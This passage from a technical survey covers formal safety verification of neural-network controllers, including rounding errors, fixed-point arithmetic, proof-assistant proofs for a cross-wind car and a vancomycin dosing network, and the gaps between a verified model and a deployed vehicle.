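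The results changed when Murray altered the networks by adding large constants in one layer that cancel in the next. A verifier that assumes real arithmetic cannot distinguish the altered networks from the originals. On the digit classifier, accuracy barely changed (98.33% instead of 98.40%), and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, the search found an image within the permitted distance that the network classified differently. For the altered photograph classifier, 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of those issued.

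Murray's new certifier rejects all of these cases. For five of six normally trained networks, it certifies nearly as many inputs as the real-arithmetic method, for example 95.50% of the digits instead of 95.74%. But on the photographs, the share falls from 46% to 19%. Running the network a second time in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the difference raises it to 33%. In 16-bit arithmetic, the certifier certifies nothing because the worst-case bounds become too large.

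Murray proved the theory in Rocq, using generative AI to write the proofs. Rocq's kernel checks the proofs, so the right parts for a person to read are the definitions, axioms and theorem statements, which Murray audited personally. The Rocq development covers only a single order of addition, but the theory's claim about all orders rests on a textbook result. The certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python and excludes tanh, whose implementation rounds in ways the theory doesn't yet cover.

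The most direct approach would be to verify the program code instead of the ideal network. Software verifiers such as ESBMC and CBMC model floating-point operations bit by bit. Manino and colleagues tested eight such verifiers on 912 small C programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools returned correct verdicts on 11% of the programs, incorrect verdicts on 3%, and no verdict on the rest, so more than one in five of their verdicts were wrong.

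One difficulty is that the C standard doesn't fix the exact results of mathematical library functions such as tanh, so the same code may give different results on two devices. Manino and colleagues gave the tools explicit code for these functions, but this hardly helped. Newer versions of the tools do better, though progress has been uneven. For now, it is more practical to prove a result about the ideal network and add an error bound.

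### Unlimited-time safety in fixed-point arithmetic

Control engineers dealt with finite precision before they used neural networks. *Automated Formal Synthesis of Provably Safe Digital Controllers for Continuous Plants*, by Abate, Bessa and colleagues, constructs safe controllers for linear plants, taking rounding into account. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) establishes safety under rounding for neural networks and for unlimited time. It extends the method of *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, which checks a network against a rule already proved safe.

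Their introductory example is a robot at distance p from a wall, which drives towards it at a chosen speed v ≥ 0 for up to T seconds before choosing again. The rule p − Tv ≥ 0 keeps it from hitting the wall in that time, and with exact arithmetic it is safe forever. But at p = 0 the only permitted speed is 0, and even a slightly higher speed causes a collision. Braking earlier only postpones the problem. If the robot creeps forward an extra millimetre each cycle, it covers a metre in a thousand cycles, even if the controller commands a speed of 0 throughout.

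No controller can fix this, because the robot has no way to undo an error. The model has to change, for example by letting the robot reverse. Teuber and colleagues therefore check the rule before they check the network. They model the situation as a game between two players, where Demon picks actions that the rule permits and Angel picks errors within stated limits. The rule is robust if Demon can always keep the system safe. They give a condition that implies robustness and that a program can decide.

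For the network, the errors simply become extra variables in the query. The verifier must show that for every state in the invariant, every permitted sensor error and every permitted output error, the resulting action still obeys the rule. In the lane-keeping example, the rule is |1.2x + u| ≤ 0.6 and the query is whether

|1.2x + N(x) + e| ≤ 0.6 for all |x| ≤ 1 and |e| ≤ 0.1.

It is true, because 1.2x + N(x) = 0.5x. This gives the same tolerance of 0.1 as the margin argument.

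The robot's controller shows how a designer can create a margin. It computes

v = M − 1/(0.01·(p + 10)).

With M = 10, the speed at the wall is exactly 0, which leaves no room for error. Teuber and colleagues lower M to 9.5, so that the robot backs away from the wall at a speed of 0.5. They prove that, with T = 1, the robot is safe even if the measured distance and the speed are each wrong by up to 0.25. At the wall, the worst sensor error makes the controller choose −0.256, and the worst output error raises this to −0.006, so the robot still doesn't move forward.

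Once the tolerance is known, a tool can search for the arithmetic that needs the least computation while keeping the error within it. Teuber and colleagues use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores a number as a whole number of small units. With five binary digits after the point, the unit is 1/32, and cutting off the remaining digits causes an error of less than 1/32. A program called Daisy chooses a word length for each variable and computes a guaranteed error bound. With 32 bits throughout, the robot's controller had an error of at most 0.0000054 and took 68 processor cycles. Since the tolerance is 0.25, Daisy could reduce the numbers to 17 bits or fewer, and the time fell to 30 cycles.

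The lane-keeping controller needs even less precision. With five binary digits after the point, the weight 0.7 becomes 22/32 = 0.6875, which changes the action by at most 0.0125. Rounding the sensor reading adds at most 0.0215, and truncating the result adds at most 0.0313. The total is about 0.065, which is within the margin, so the vehicle stays in its lane. With four digits, the same calculation gives 0.118, which exceeds the margin, so this argument doesn't prove that the four-digit controller is safe, although it may be.

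Teuber and colleagues also applied the method to networks for cruise control and for two of the warnings in an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

| Network | ReLU neurons | Check without errors | Check with errors | Word length needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 256 | 2 min | 9 min | 32 bits |
| Cruise control, three choices | 256 | 59 s | 1 min | 32 bits |
| "Do not climb" | 270 | 19 min | 27 min | 42 bits |
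| "Do not descend" | 270 | 16 min | 19 min | 42 bits |

The first case had a published safety proof for the ideal network, but its rule turned out not to be robust. The rule let the car approach as long as braking with full force would just avoid a crash, with no allowance for braking slightly less hard. Teuber and colleagues revised the rule and proved it safe again. So a rule with zero margin can occur in a careful proof about a realistic system.

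The other networks choose from a short list of actions by comparing scores. The margin argument doesn't apply directly to them, since a tiny error can switch the choice from accelerating to braking. But if every score is wrong by at most ε, the deployed network can only pick an action whose ideal score is within 2ε of the best. So it is enough to show that all such actions are safe, which is plausible near the boundary between two sensible choices.

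In the first case, Daisy needed 32 bits just to guarantee an acceleration error of at most 1.0. The true error is probably far smaller, which fits Isychev and Lohar's finding that tools with guaranteed bounds are too conservative.

The guarantee still depends on several unverified programs, including Daisy and nnenum, which is used to check the network. Murray lists nnenum among the verifiers that do not account for their own rounding errors. Teuber and colleagues have therefore solved the problem of rounding in the deployed network, but not inside the verifier.

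### Controllers that compute without rounding

Jia and Rinard suggested avoiding floating point by using quantised networks, which compute with small whole numbers. Unless they overflow, whole numbers give the same sum in any order, so nobody can design a network whose behaviour depends on the order of addition. *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (2025) describes how to train quantised controllers and run them on FPGAs, chips with reconfigurable circuits.

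Exact verification is harder in theory for a quantised network than for the ideal one. Teuber and colleagues cite a result that verifying a quantised network is PSPACE-hard, whereas the query about a single pass through an ideal ReLU network is NP-complete. The tools for quantised networks also work at the level of bits and cannot handle the polynomial conditions that come from the plant. Teuber and colleagues therefore verify the ideal network and bound the difference between it and the quantised one.

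In a more radical design, Kresse and colleagues make the trained controller a Boolean circuit. They train it with gradient descent, as for other networks, but the result consists mainly of lookup tables, each storing 64 bits that map six input bits to one output bit. The circuit divides the state space into finitely many boxes and assigns one fixed action to each. An FPGA can implement these tables directly, so the model and the device use the same bits, as in hardware model checking.

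A table with four rows is enough to keep the vehicle from the running example in its lane:

| State x | Action u | Next state, with wind |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | 0.7 | −0.9 to 0.5 |
| −0.5 to 0 | 0.1 | −0.9 to 0.5 |
| 0 to 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 to 0.9 |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.7 | −0.5 to 0.9 |

Checking each row takes two multiplications and a few additions, and requires no reasoning about neurons. The set |x| ≤ 1 is an invariant with the same margin of 0.1 as before.

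The sensor still measures a real quantity, and near the edge of a box its reading may fall on the wrong side. If the vehicle is at 0.5 + d but the controller uses the third row, the next state can be as large as 0.9 + 1.2d. This stays within 1 if d is at most 0.083, so the margin also covers sensor errors up to that size.

Finding an invariant for a larger plant takes more work. If Kresse and colleagues' program finds that the system can reach an unsafe box, it changes the actions of individual boxes and tries again. They repaired controllers for cruise control, docking and a car this way. Only the controller's half of the loop is free of rounding. The program must still enclose the plant's motion between control steps, and Kresse and colleagues assume these enclosures are sound.

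## Continuous dynamics and safety proofs for unlimited time

A controller acts at intervals, but the plant keeps moving in between. A safety proof for a physical system has to cover that motion too, for as long as the system runs.

Reachability tools such as CORA and JuliaReach enclose the continuous motion in a sequence of sets, each computed from the last. A computer can store only certain shapes, so each set includes some states that the plant cannot reach, and these become starting points for the next time interval.

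Suppose a plant rotates its state by 45 degrees around the origin at every step, and a tool encloses the result in an upright square. To contain a square turned by 45 degrees, an upright square must be √2 times as wide. After eight steps every state is back where it began, but the computed square is 16 times as wide as the first. Real tools use better shapes, which slow this growth but don't generally stop it. According to Daggitt and colleagues, proofs from these tools rarely cover more than a few hundred time steps. This is a problem for systems such as cruise control, whose safety shouldn't depend on the length of the trip.

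An inductive invariant avoids this growth because the check covers only one step. Proof assistants are well suited to the induction that extends the result to unlimited time. However, a person usually has to find the invariant.

### Splitting the proof in two

Let N be the network, S the conventional software around it, W the physical world and Φ the safety property of the whole system. Daggitt and colleagues look for a condition ψ on the controller that makes both of these statements true:

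1. ψ(N)
2. For every function f, ψ(f) implies Φ(W(S(f))).

Together the two statements give Φ(W(S(N))), the safety of the actual system. A network solver proves the first statement, and a person proves the second in a proof assistant. Because the second statement applies to every function f, its proof does not involve weights or layers.

For the lane-keeping controller, ψ(f) could be the rule from earlier, |1.2x + f(x)| ≤ 0.6 whenever |x| ≤ 1.

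The split only works if both proofs use the same ψ. If ψ had a wrong sign or unit in one of them, both proofs could be correct but couldn't be combined. The language Vehicle is meant to prevent this. An engineer writes ψ once, in physical quantities, and Vehicle translates it into a training objective, a set of queries for the solver Marabou, and definitions for a proof assistant.

### A car in a cross-wind

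The first example of Daggitt and colleagues is a problem that Boyer, Green and Moore published in 1990, with a neural network in place of the original hand-written controller. A car drives along a straight road while the wind pushes it sideways. The state consists of the wind speed w, the car's position p relative to the centre line, its sideways velocity v, and the latest sensor reading s. In each step:

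- w' = w + d, where the wind shift d is at most 1 in either direction
- p' = p + v + w'
- s' = p' + e, where the sensor error e is at most 0.25 in either direction
- v' = v + f(s', s)

The controller f reads the new and the previous sensor value and outputs a change in velocity. The road extends 3 units to either side. The condition ψ requires that whenever both readings are within 3.25 of the centre,

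|f(s', s) + 2s' − s| < 1.25.

The rule f(s', s) = s − 2s' makes the left side 0, so a network satisfies ψ if its output stays within 1.25 of the rule's output.

To find an invariant, it helps to ask where the car will be next if the wind stays the same. The answer is p + v + w. Let J be the set of states with

|p + v + w| < 2, |p| < 3 and |s − p| ≤ 0.25.

Take any state in J. The new position is p' = (p + v + w) + d, so |p'| < 2 + 1 = 3 and the car is still on the road. The new sensor reading is within 0.25 of p' by assumption. For the new prediction, note that v + w' = p' − p. Therefore

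p' + v' + w' = 2p' − p + f(s', s) = [f(s', s) + 2s' − s] − 2e + (s − p).

Both readings are within 3.25, so ψ applies and the bracket has absolute value less than 1.25. The two sensor errors add at most 0.5 and 0.25. The total is less than 2, so the next state is also in J. A car that starts with all four numbers at 0 is in J, so it never leaves the road.

The bounds add up to the full width of the road (1 + 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3). The 1.25 must therefore also cover any rounding errors in the deployed network, so the solver should prove ψ with a bound slightly below 1.25.

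A search that adds up bounded sets of reachable states step by step never finishes on this example, because the full set is unbounded. The wind may shift by 1 in the same direction in every step, so it can eventually reach any speed, and v has to grow equally large in the opposite direction. J contains all of these states because it limits only the sum p + v + w. The query about the network is still small, because the network reads only two sensor values, both within 3.25.

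The model lets the car move sideways at any speed, which no real car can do, so the controller's task is easier than in reality. The model also treats time as discrete steps, and Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that differential equations would describe the car better.

### One proof in four proof assistants

In the Agda version, a function computes the car's state after any finite list of wind shifts and sensor errors, and the safety proof is an induction over that list. The proof covers unlimited time because only finitely many steps come before any given step. Daggitt and colleagues repeated the proof in Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra.

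| | Agda | Rocq | Isabelle/HOL | Imandra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Rational | Real | Real | Real |
| How ψ(N) enters | Postulated network, with a call back to Vehicle | Axiom | Assumption of a locale | Axiom |
| Detects a changed network file | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| New supporting code, in lines | 396 | 1,158 | 178 | 1,739 |

Agda's standard library has no real numbers, so Vehicle uses rational numbers instead, which is sound only for networks without functions such as tanh. Isabelle needed little new code because it already had a library for tensors, the arrays of numbers that networks take as input and output.

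Vehicle stores a fingerprint of the network file when the solver succeeds so that it can detect changes to the file. The proof assistant later calls Vehicle to compare the fingerprint with the current file, so the solver does not have to run again every time someone opens the proof.

### A controller for antibiotic doses

The second example, which has continuous dynamics, is the dosing of vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much of it damages the kidneys, and too little leaves the infection untreated. *Vancomycert* describes a network that chooses each dose from the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The proof must show that the concentration never exceeds a limit C_safe.

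The pharmacological model treats the body as a single volume of fluid. A dose D given at time 0 adds this much to the concentration at time t:

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

Here kₐ is the absorption rate, kₑ the elimination rate and V the volume, and kₐ and kₑ must differ. The concentration rises while the body absorbs the dose and then falls. With doses at regular intervals, the total concentration is the sum of the contributions of all doses so far. This sum is exact because elimination in this model is proportional to the concentration. *Vancomycert* calls it an over-approximation, on the grounds that the body eliminates more of the drug at higher concentrations.

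Setting the derivative of C to zero gives the time of the peak,

t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ),

which is the same for every dose size. The condition on the controller is that for every concentration c from 0 to C_safe,

c + C(f(c), t*) ≤ C_safe.

The condition requires the present concentration plus the peak of the new dose to stay within the limit. The network's other four inputs don't appear in it because the solver proves the condition for all their values within certain ranges. With t* fixed, both exponentials are constants, so the condition is linear in c and in the dose, as Marabou requires.

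The proof is by induction on the number of doses and assumes that doses are at least t* apart. When the controller gives a new dose, the total c is at most C_safe by the induction hypothesis. All earlier doses have passed their peaks, so their contributions can only fall. The new dose adds at most its own peak. By ψ, c plus that peak is at most C_safe, so the total stays within the limit at every later moment, including between doses.

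### Irrational constants and a missing margin

The two exponentials are usually irrational, and Vehicle cannot express them. The user therefore supplies lower and upper bounds. In the Rocq file that Daggitt and colleagues print, kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V = 10 and C_safe = 30. The peak comes at t* ≈ 0.251, and the bounds are

- 0.4149 ≤ e^(−kₑt*) ≤ 0.4150
- 0.3227 ≤ e^(−kₐt*) ≤ 0.3228

The solver must use the largest possible difference, 0.4150 − 0.3227 = 0.0923. The condition then becomes c + 0.041535·(dose) ≤ 30. At a concentration of 20, it permits doses up to about 240.8, only slightly below the 241.0 that the exact constants would permit. CoqInterval, a Rocq library for verified numerical bounds, proves that the constants lie between the supplied numbers.

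If kₐ is smaller than kₑ, both the fraction in front and the difference of the exponentials become negative, and the solver has to use the opposite bounds. The specification contains both cases.

Strict inequalities caused another problem. Marabou's constraints include their endpoints, so a failed search for a violation establishes a strict inequality. But a strict version of the condition is impossible to satisfy at c = 30, because the dose would have to be greater than 0 and also add less than 0. *Vancomycert* avoids this by splitting the range at 99% of C_safe. Up to that point, the network has to satisfy the strict condition. Above it, the network's dose has to be smaller than a tiny number ε, which is 0.001 in the printed file, and the proof counts any such dose as zero. A real device would have to withhold these tiny doses too for the theorem to describe it. This is again an invariant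 without a margin, because a patient exactly at the limit can't safely receive any dose.

Marabou confirmed the conditions for the trained network, which has two hidden layers with 128 and 64 neurons. The Rocq proof has about 1,200 lines and uses about 200 definitions and lemmas from existing libraries, mostly for algebra and calculus. It also needed a new lemma on the derivative of the maximum of two functions, which is now part of Rocq's main analysis library. Daggitt and colleagues believe this is the first proof in a general-purpose proof assistant that a continuous system with a neural controller is safe for unlimited time.

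### The patient in the model

The theorem begins "for any initial concentration c" up to C_safe, but it doesn't fully cover patients who already have vancomycin in their blood. The total in the theorem includes only the doses that the controller gives, and c is used only to choose the first dose. If a patient starts at 20, the formal total at time 0 is still 0. The second dose in the model also depends on a concentration that leaves out the drug initially in the blood, whereas a real sensor would measure all of it.

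The theorem is adequate for a patient who starts with no vancomycin, but for anyone else it limits only what the controller has added. Adding a term c·e^(−kₑt) for the drug already in the blood looks like an easy fix. This term falls over time, so the induction works as before, provided that the body has fully absorbed any earlier doses. The condition ψ already includes c, so the network would not need a new proof.

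Other gaps come from the model itself:

- The formula describes a drug that patients swallow. For severe infections, hospitals normally give vancomycin by infusion, because the gut absorbs very little of it.
- The constants kₐ, kₑ and V are known exactly and never change. If a patient's kidneys deteriorate during treatment, kₑ falls and the proof no longer applies.
- The controller measures the concentration without error. The cross-wind example is more careful on this point.
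- The condition covers temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C, so a patient with a fever of 40.5 °C has no guarantee. There are similar limits for the other inputs. The Rocq theorem also keeps these inputs fixed for the whole treatment, although the argument would still work if they varied within their ranges.

The theorem also does not show that the treatment works, since a network that almost never gives the drug would pass. The training data came from 50 simulated patients, and *Vancomycert* does not evaluate the network's medical performance because its purpose was to show that a network can satisfy the condition.

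### A logic for differential equations

The dosing proof relies on an explicit formula for the concentration, but many differential equations have no explicit solution. Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a logic for reasoning about the equations themselves, and KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for it. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer use dL in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*.

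In dL, one describes a system as a program. Besides ordinary assignments, sequences and loops, such a program can contain

- x := \*, which gives x an arbitrary value
- ?Q, which lets only those runs continue in which Q holds
- α ∪ β, which runs either α or β
- x' = g(x) & Q, which lets x follow a differential equation for any length of time while Q holds (here x' is a rate of change instead of a next state).

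The formula [α]P means that P holds after every possible run of α. The safety of a controlled system then takes the form

start → [(control; plant)\*] safe,

where the star allows any number of rounds. Since the plant may stop at any point of its motion, the formula also covers the time between control decisions. The proof uses an invariant for the loop. For a differential equation, one can prove an invariant from the rates of change, without solving the equation, much as with the barrier functions described earlier.

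The "control" part usually isn't one particular controller. It is a control envelope, a description of all the actions that are safe in each state. Take a car that approaches a slower car ahead. Let p be the gap, s the closing speed, B the strongest braking and T the longest time between decisions. The car needs a distance of s²/(2B) to bring the closing speed to zero, so the invariant is that p is positive and at least s²/(2B). Full braking is always in the envelope. Holding the present speed is in the envelope if

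2B·(p − sT) > s²,

because the car must still be able to stop after another T seconds at that speed. With B = 100, T = 0.1 and s = 100, the stopping distance is 50 and the car closes another 10 before its next decision, so the gap has to exceed 60. A similar but longer condition covers all other accelerations.

An envelope of this kind can exist long before anyone trains a network. For aircraft collision avoidance, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer took their envelope from an earlier dL proof by Jeannin and colleagues.

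### From the envelope to a query

The existing method ModelPlex turns an envelope into a formula about a state and an action, which holds only if the envelope permits that action. The verifier checks whether the network's action violates this formula in any state of the invariant. If a sound verifier shows that it never does, the closed loop is safe for unlimited time. To prove this, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer describe the network as a dL program that gives the action an arbitrary value and then tests whether that value equals the network's output. Every run of this program from a state in the invariant is then also a run of the envelope, so the envelope's safety carries over.

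The query is nonlinear, however. The condition for a general acceleration contains the square of the speed after T seconds, which depends on the network's output. It also combines many cases with "and" and "or". Most network verifiers accept only linear constraints in a fixed format. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer therefore developed a second method, Mosaic:

1. It encloses every curved constraint between straight-line approximations.
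2. It divides the input space into regions that don't overlap, each with a linear query, and passes these queries to the verifier nnenum.
3. When nnenum finds a possible counterexample, it returns a whole region in which the network is a single linear function (plus a constant).
4. The SMT solver z3 checks the original curved constraints in that region. The linear function replaces the network, so the formula contains only the few input variables.

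Step 4 removes the false alarms that the approximations cause. In exact arithmetic, the method is sound and complete for polynomial constraints and ReLU-type networks. Step 2 keeps the number of queries manageable. One of the aircraft queries could expand into up to 39 trillion combinations of constraints, but Mosaic needed only about 19,000 queries.

### Cruise control, aircraft and a Zeppelin

| Controller | Result | Time |
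|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 4 layers of 64 neurons | Unsafe for about 3% of inputs | 87 s |
| The same after retraining | Safe except at very small gaps | 124 s |
| Aircraft, after "do not climb" | Safe | 21 min |
| Aircraft, after "do not descend" | Safe | 17 min |
| Aircraft, after six other advisories | All six unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 h each |
| Zeppelin in gusty wind | Unsafe for large parts of the input space | 4.1 h |

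The first cruise-control network could cause a crash. The program lists every region with a counterexample, so Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer could start some of the new training runs in those regions. After two rounds, the network was safe except at gaps below 0.08, where the car would need a separate emergency brake.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer also gave four reachability tools 0.009% of the cruise-control states to check. Only NNV proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to show that the car is safe for a tenth of a second. Five general SMT solvers and Mathematica gave no answer on the whole network query. Cruise control is a common safety benchmark for neural controllers, but the researchers trained these networks and wrote the dL model themselves.

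The aircraft system uses a separate network for each previous advisory, and each network has six layers of 45 neurons. In one counterexample, the system has told the pilot to climb, the network then tells the pilot to descend, and a near-collision follows six seconds later. The two "safe" results hold only if the other aircraft flies level, and both networks have counterexamples when it climbs or descends. The result for "do not climb" depended on step 4 of Mosaic, because approximations alone produced false counterexamples.

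The Zeppelin example shows that good test results don't prove a controller safe. After 1.4 million training steps, the network flew for 30,000 steps without hitting an obstacle, yet it chose unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The simulated gusts were random and rarely occurred in the sequences that lead to a crash.

### The axiom at the joint

In this work, KeYmaera X proved the envelope safe and a network verifier answered the query, but the theorem combining the two results has only a pen-and-paper proof. No machine check confirms that the query came from that envelope, or that the two results together imply safety.

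Daggitt and colleagues moved the joining step into the proof assistant, which checks that ψ implies safety. But ψ(N) still comes from outside the proof assistant. In Rocq, Vehicle declares a function called "controller" with a type but no definition or network weights, then adds an axiom that this function satisfies ψ.

If Marabou gave a wrong answer, the safety theorem would still be correct, but it would be about some function other than the network in the car, and no check inside Rocq could reveal this. The wrong answer would not make Rocq inconsistent, as the axiom by_smt could, because some function does satisfy ψ (for the car, s − 2s' does) and the Rocq file contains no other fact about the controller that could contradict the axiom that it satisfies ψ.

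A mistake in the translation could go unnoticed in the same way. The car's network takes each sensor value x in the scaled form (x + 4)/8. If the translation lost the brackets and produced x + 4/8, the same proof would still go through, because it treats the network and its scaling as one unknown function. The theorem would then describe a car that feeds its network the wrong numbers. Daggitt and colleagues consider such mismatches unlikely because Vehicle is a small language. Their soundness argument for the translation is only on paper and assumes that Vehicle's type checker is correct.

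Isabelle's version has the cleanest form. The result is stated in a locale, which is a collection of theorems with shared assumptions, so the result is that any controller satisfying ψ is safe, and it adds no axiom to Isabelle. Applying the theorem to a particular network requires a proof that the network satisfies ψ, which doesn't currently exist in Isabelle.

### Importing a checked certificate

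Replacing the axiom with a theorem would take four things:

1. a definition of the actual network in the proof assistant, with its weights as exact numbers
2. a certificate from the solver for every query that Vehicle derives from ψ
3. a checker for these certificates, with a soundness proof in the same proof assistant
4. a proof that the queries together imply ψ for the defined network, including the scaling of its inputs.

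For ReLU networks, Marabou can produce the certificates, and Desmartin and colleagues' checker in Imandra covers the third item. The cross-wind proof is also in Imandra, so it is the obvious candidate for a first complete proof. The dosing controller is harder because its safety proof needs exponentials and derivatives, which Imandra's libraries lack, so someone would have to rebuild the checker in Rocq.

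Daggitt and colleagues doubt that the first item is practical in general. PyTorch has about 3,500 operators, while earlier attempts to define networks in proof assistants supported three and ran into problems of scale. I expect the obstacle to be smaller for controllers like these.

The dosing network has 9,089 weights and biases and consists only of linear maps and ReLUs. Kaufmann and Saccomani's work on multipliers also suggests that a proof assistant can handle large certificates if it runs the checker as compiled code. *Vancomycert* and Daggitt and colleagues both list certificates as future work.

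The dL approach would need more. A certificate for a Mosaic run would have to show that the regions cover the whole invariant and that the straight-line approximations enclose the curved constraints. It would also have to justify z3's answers about polynomials, which Farkas multipliers alone cannot do. Finally, the joining theorem would need a machine-checked proof, which could build on the existing formalisations of dL in Isabelle, Rocq and PVS.

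## What a machine-checked verifier leaves unchecked

If the work just described is completed, a proof assistant will hold the network's weights, check a certificate for every query, and prove that the closed loop is safe for unlimited time. That theorem is about the weights and an equation that models the vehicle, but the real vehicle runs a compiled program that reads a sensor. Several steps connect the theorem to the vehicle, and any of them can fail even if the proof is correct.

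### From the trained weights to the vehicle

The first step is to export the network, which engineers usually train in a framework such as PyTorch and save as ONNX, the file format that most network verifiers read. George and colleagues point out that one common export method runs the program once and records the operations it performs, so it can miss branches that this run didn't take. For example, a controller might use one set of weights below 20 metres per second and another above. Exporting it with an input speed of 10 metres per second would save only the first set. A verifier could then correctly prove the file safe, but the car would run the original program, including the second set of weights, which the verifier never checked.

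The solver must also interpret the query as its writer intended. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the usual query language, had no precise grammar. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that solvers implemented mutually incompatible variants as a result.

The network has to run on the vehicle's own processor. The tools and languages used for training may not suit an embedded system, so engineers often have to rebuild the network for it, and a compiler that reorders a sum can change the output. Avionics companies can use CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof in Coq. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) notes that using it takes no extra effort from programmers. But CompCert starts from C, so the translation from ONNX to C needs a separate correctness argument.

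The remaining steps connect the program to the physical world. There seem to be no published cases of a verified controller failing at one of these steps, so the example here is the lane-keeping controller. In each row below, the wind is at its maximum of 0.4 at every step.

| Broken assumption | Successive positions |
|---|---|
| Scaling: the network receives x/2 instead of x | 0.5, 0.825, 1.10 |
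| Sensor: the reading is stuck at 0 | 0.5, 1.0, 1.6 |
| Timing: the processor misses two updates and keeps applying its last action | −0.5, 0.15, 0.93, 1.87 |
| Plant: the factor 1.2 is really 1.5 | 0.5, 0.8, 1.04 |

The vehicle leaves its lane every time, although the theorem about |x| ≤ 1 is still true.

Timing also affects how much a verifier can prove. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues studied a taxiing aircraft that must stay on the runway. With one control update per second, a method for fixed update rates proved 90% of the state space safe. With ten updates per second it proved 76%, and with a hundred it proved nothing, because the approximation errors add up. An engineer who verifies the slow version and installs the fast one has no guarantee. Their own method, which assumes that the controller acts continuously, proved 84% safe. Real hardware fits neither assumption because its update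 rate fluctuates slightly, a case they leave to future work.

### Stating the query precisely

A VNN-LIB query refers to a network in a separate ONNX file, unlike a query in the SMT solvers' standard language, which contains the whole problem. ONNX has no formal semantics, meaning no mathematical definition of what each file computes. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of ONNX, but as of 2026 it had announced no release date.

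Roy and colleagues define VNN-LIB 2.0 relative to what they call a network theory, which lists everything a file format has to supply, including its number types, its arithmetic, and the function that each network file computes. A new ONNX version therefore changes only the contents of that list, not the query language.

In the new language, half of the rule for the lane-keeping controller looks like this:

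```
(declare-network controller
  (declare-input  x real [1])
  (declare-output u real [1]))
(assert (>= x[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= x[0] 1.0))
(assert (> (+ (* 1.2 x[0]) u[0]) 0.6))
```

If a solver returns "unsatisfiable", then 1.2x + N(x) never exceeds 0.6 for |x| ≤ 1. Version 1.0 could describe only one network with one input and one output, so engineers had to merge networks before verifying them, and the merged file was not the one they deployed. Version 2.0 accepts several networks in one query.

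Version 1.0 gave users no way to state whether they meant the ideal network, which most solvers analyse, or the deployed one. In version 2.0, a user who writes "real" explicitly allows the solver to analyse the ideal network and accepts that the result may not hold for the deployed one. If the user writes "float32" instead, the answer must be about 32-bit arithmetic.

Neither "float32" nor "real" fits a controller exactly. VNN-LIB 2.0 doesn't allow mixed number types in a comparison, so "float32" also rounds the plant's term 1.2x, although the vehicle's position is not a 32-bit number. With "real", the plant is modelled correctly but the network's rounding is ignored. A network theory also assigns a single function to each file, so it has to fix one order of addition, and a device that adds in another order computes a different function. Engineers still need a margin to cover these differences.

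Roy and colleagues formalised the whole standard in Agda. The formalisation checks that the grammar, type rules and semantics fit together, and future proofs about solvers or certificate checkers can use it as an exact definition. It doesn't prove any existing solver correct. The standard also can't yet express a network's derivatives, which the continuous-time conditions on barrier functions need, and it doesn't yet have a common format for certificates. Roy and colleagues have received proposals for both.

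A query written in a precise language can still state the wrong property. If an engineer types 0.8 instead of 0.6 in the query, a network can pass the check and still let the vehicle reach 1.2. The Vehicle tool prevents this particular mistake by generating the query from the same rule that the system proof uses.

### Specifications for a camera

A typical safety property for a circuit is that two devices never use the same wire at once, and every signal it refers to has a name in the design file. A safety property for a controller that reads position and speed is about physical quantities, so it requires a plant model, but it is still a formula.

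When a controller uses a camera, the network's input is an image, but the property is still about the aircraft's position. The proof therefore needs a description of the images the camera might take from each position. No formula separates images that show a runway from those that don't, and ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues note that there is no established way to describe mathematically the images a real system may encounter.

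The taxiing study follows earlier work in replacing the camera with a second neural network, a generator trained to produce runway pictures. The generator takes the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent variation in the surroundings. Its pictures are greyscale and 8 by 16 pixels, whereas the original images are in colour and 200 by 360. The first generator was also too complicated, so the study uses a smaller network that imitates it. Joining this smaller network to the controller gives one network with four inputs, which a verifier can handle.

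A proof about this combined network covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator can't produce images of a wet runway or another aircraft's shadow, the proof doesn't cover those conditions, and no certificate checker would detect the omission.

Even for the generator's own pictures, the 84% safe area is not fully proved. It depends on error bounds for the linear formulas that approximate the network in each cell. α,β-CROWN and nnenum could neither confirm nor refute these bounds for about 80% of the cells, and most queries still ran out of time when α,β-CROWN had 12 hours. The verifiers also found a few counterexamples, which exceeded the bounds by about 5%. Widening all bounds by 10% reduced the safe area to 83%, but the verifiers did no better.

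Another approach is to leave images out of the proof and assume a limit on the error of the position estimate. If the lane-keeping controller reads x + e instead of x, the next state changes by 0.7e, so the margin of 0.1 covers any error up to about 0.14. The assumption is now about a single measurable quantity, so engineers can test a camera system against it, but the tests will not prove that the error on the next image will be within the limit.

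### After retraining

Retraining calls for a new network query, but a system proof that covers every controller obeying a stated rule still holds.

VNN-LIB 2.0 may offer a shortcut. A query can declare that two networks have the same structure but different weights, and Roy and colleagues name comparison after retraining as a use for this. The solver can then transfer bounds from one network to the other, which they expect to save a lot of time. For the lane-keeping controller, it would be enough to show that the old and new outputs never differ by more than 0.1 for |x| ≤ 1, since the margin covers such a difference. But each new version has to be compared with the original, because ten rounds of retraining that each change the output by 0.1 could add up to a change of 1.

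Reuse ends when the plant, the safe region or the rule changes. It also ends if engineers retrain a barrier function together with the controller, because that changes the invariant.

### What a certifying authority asks for

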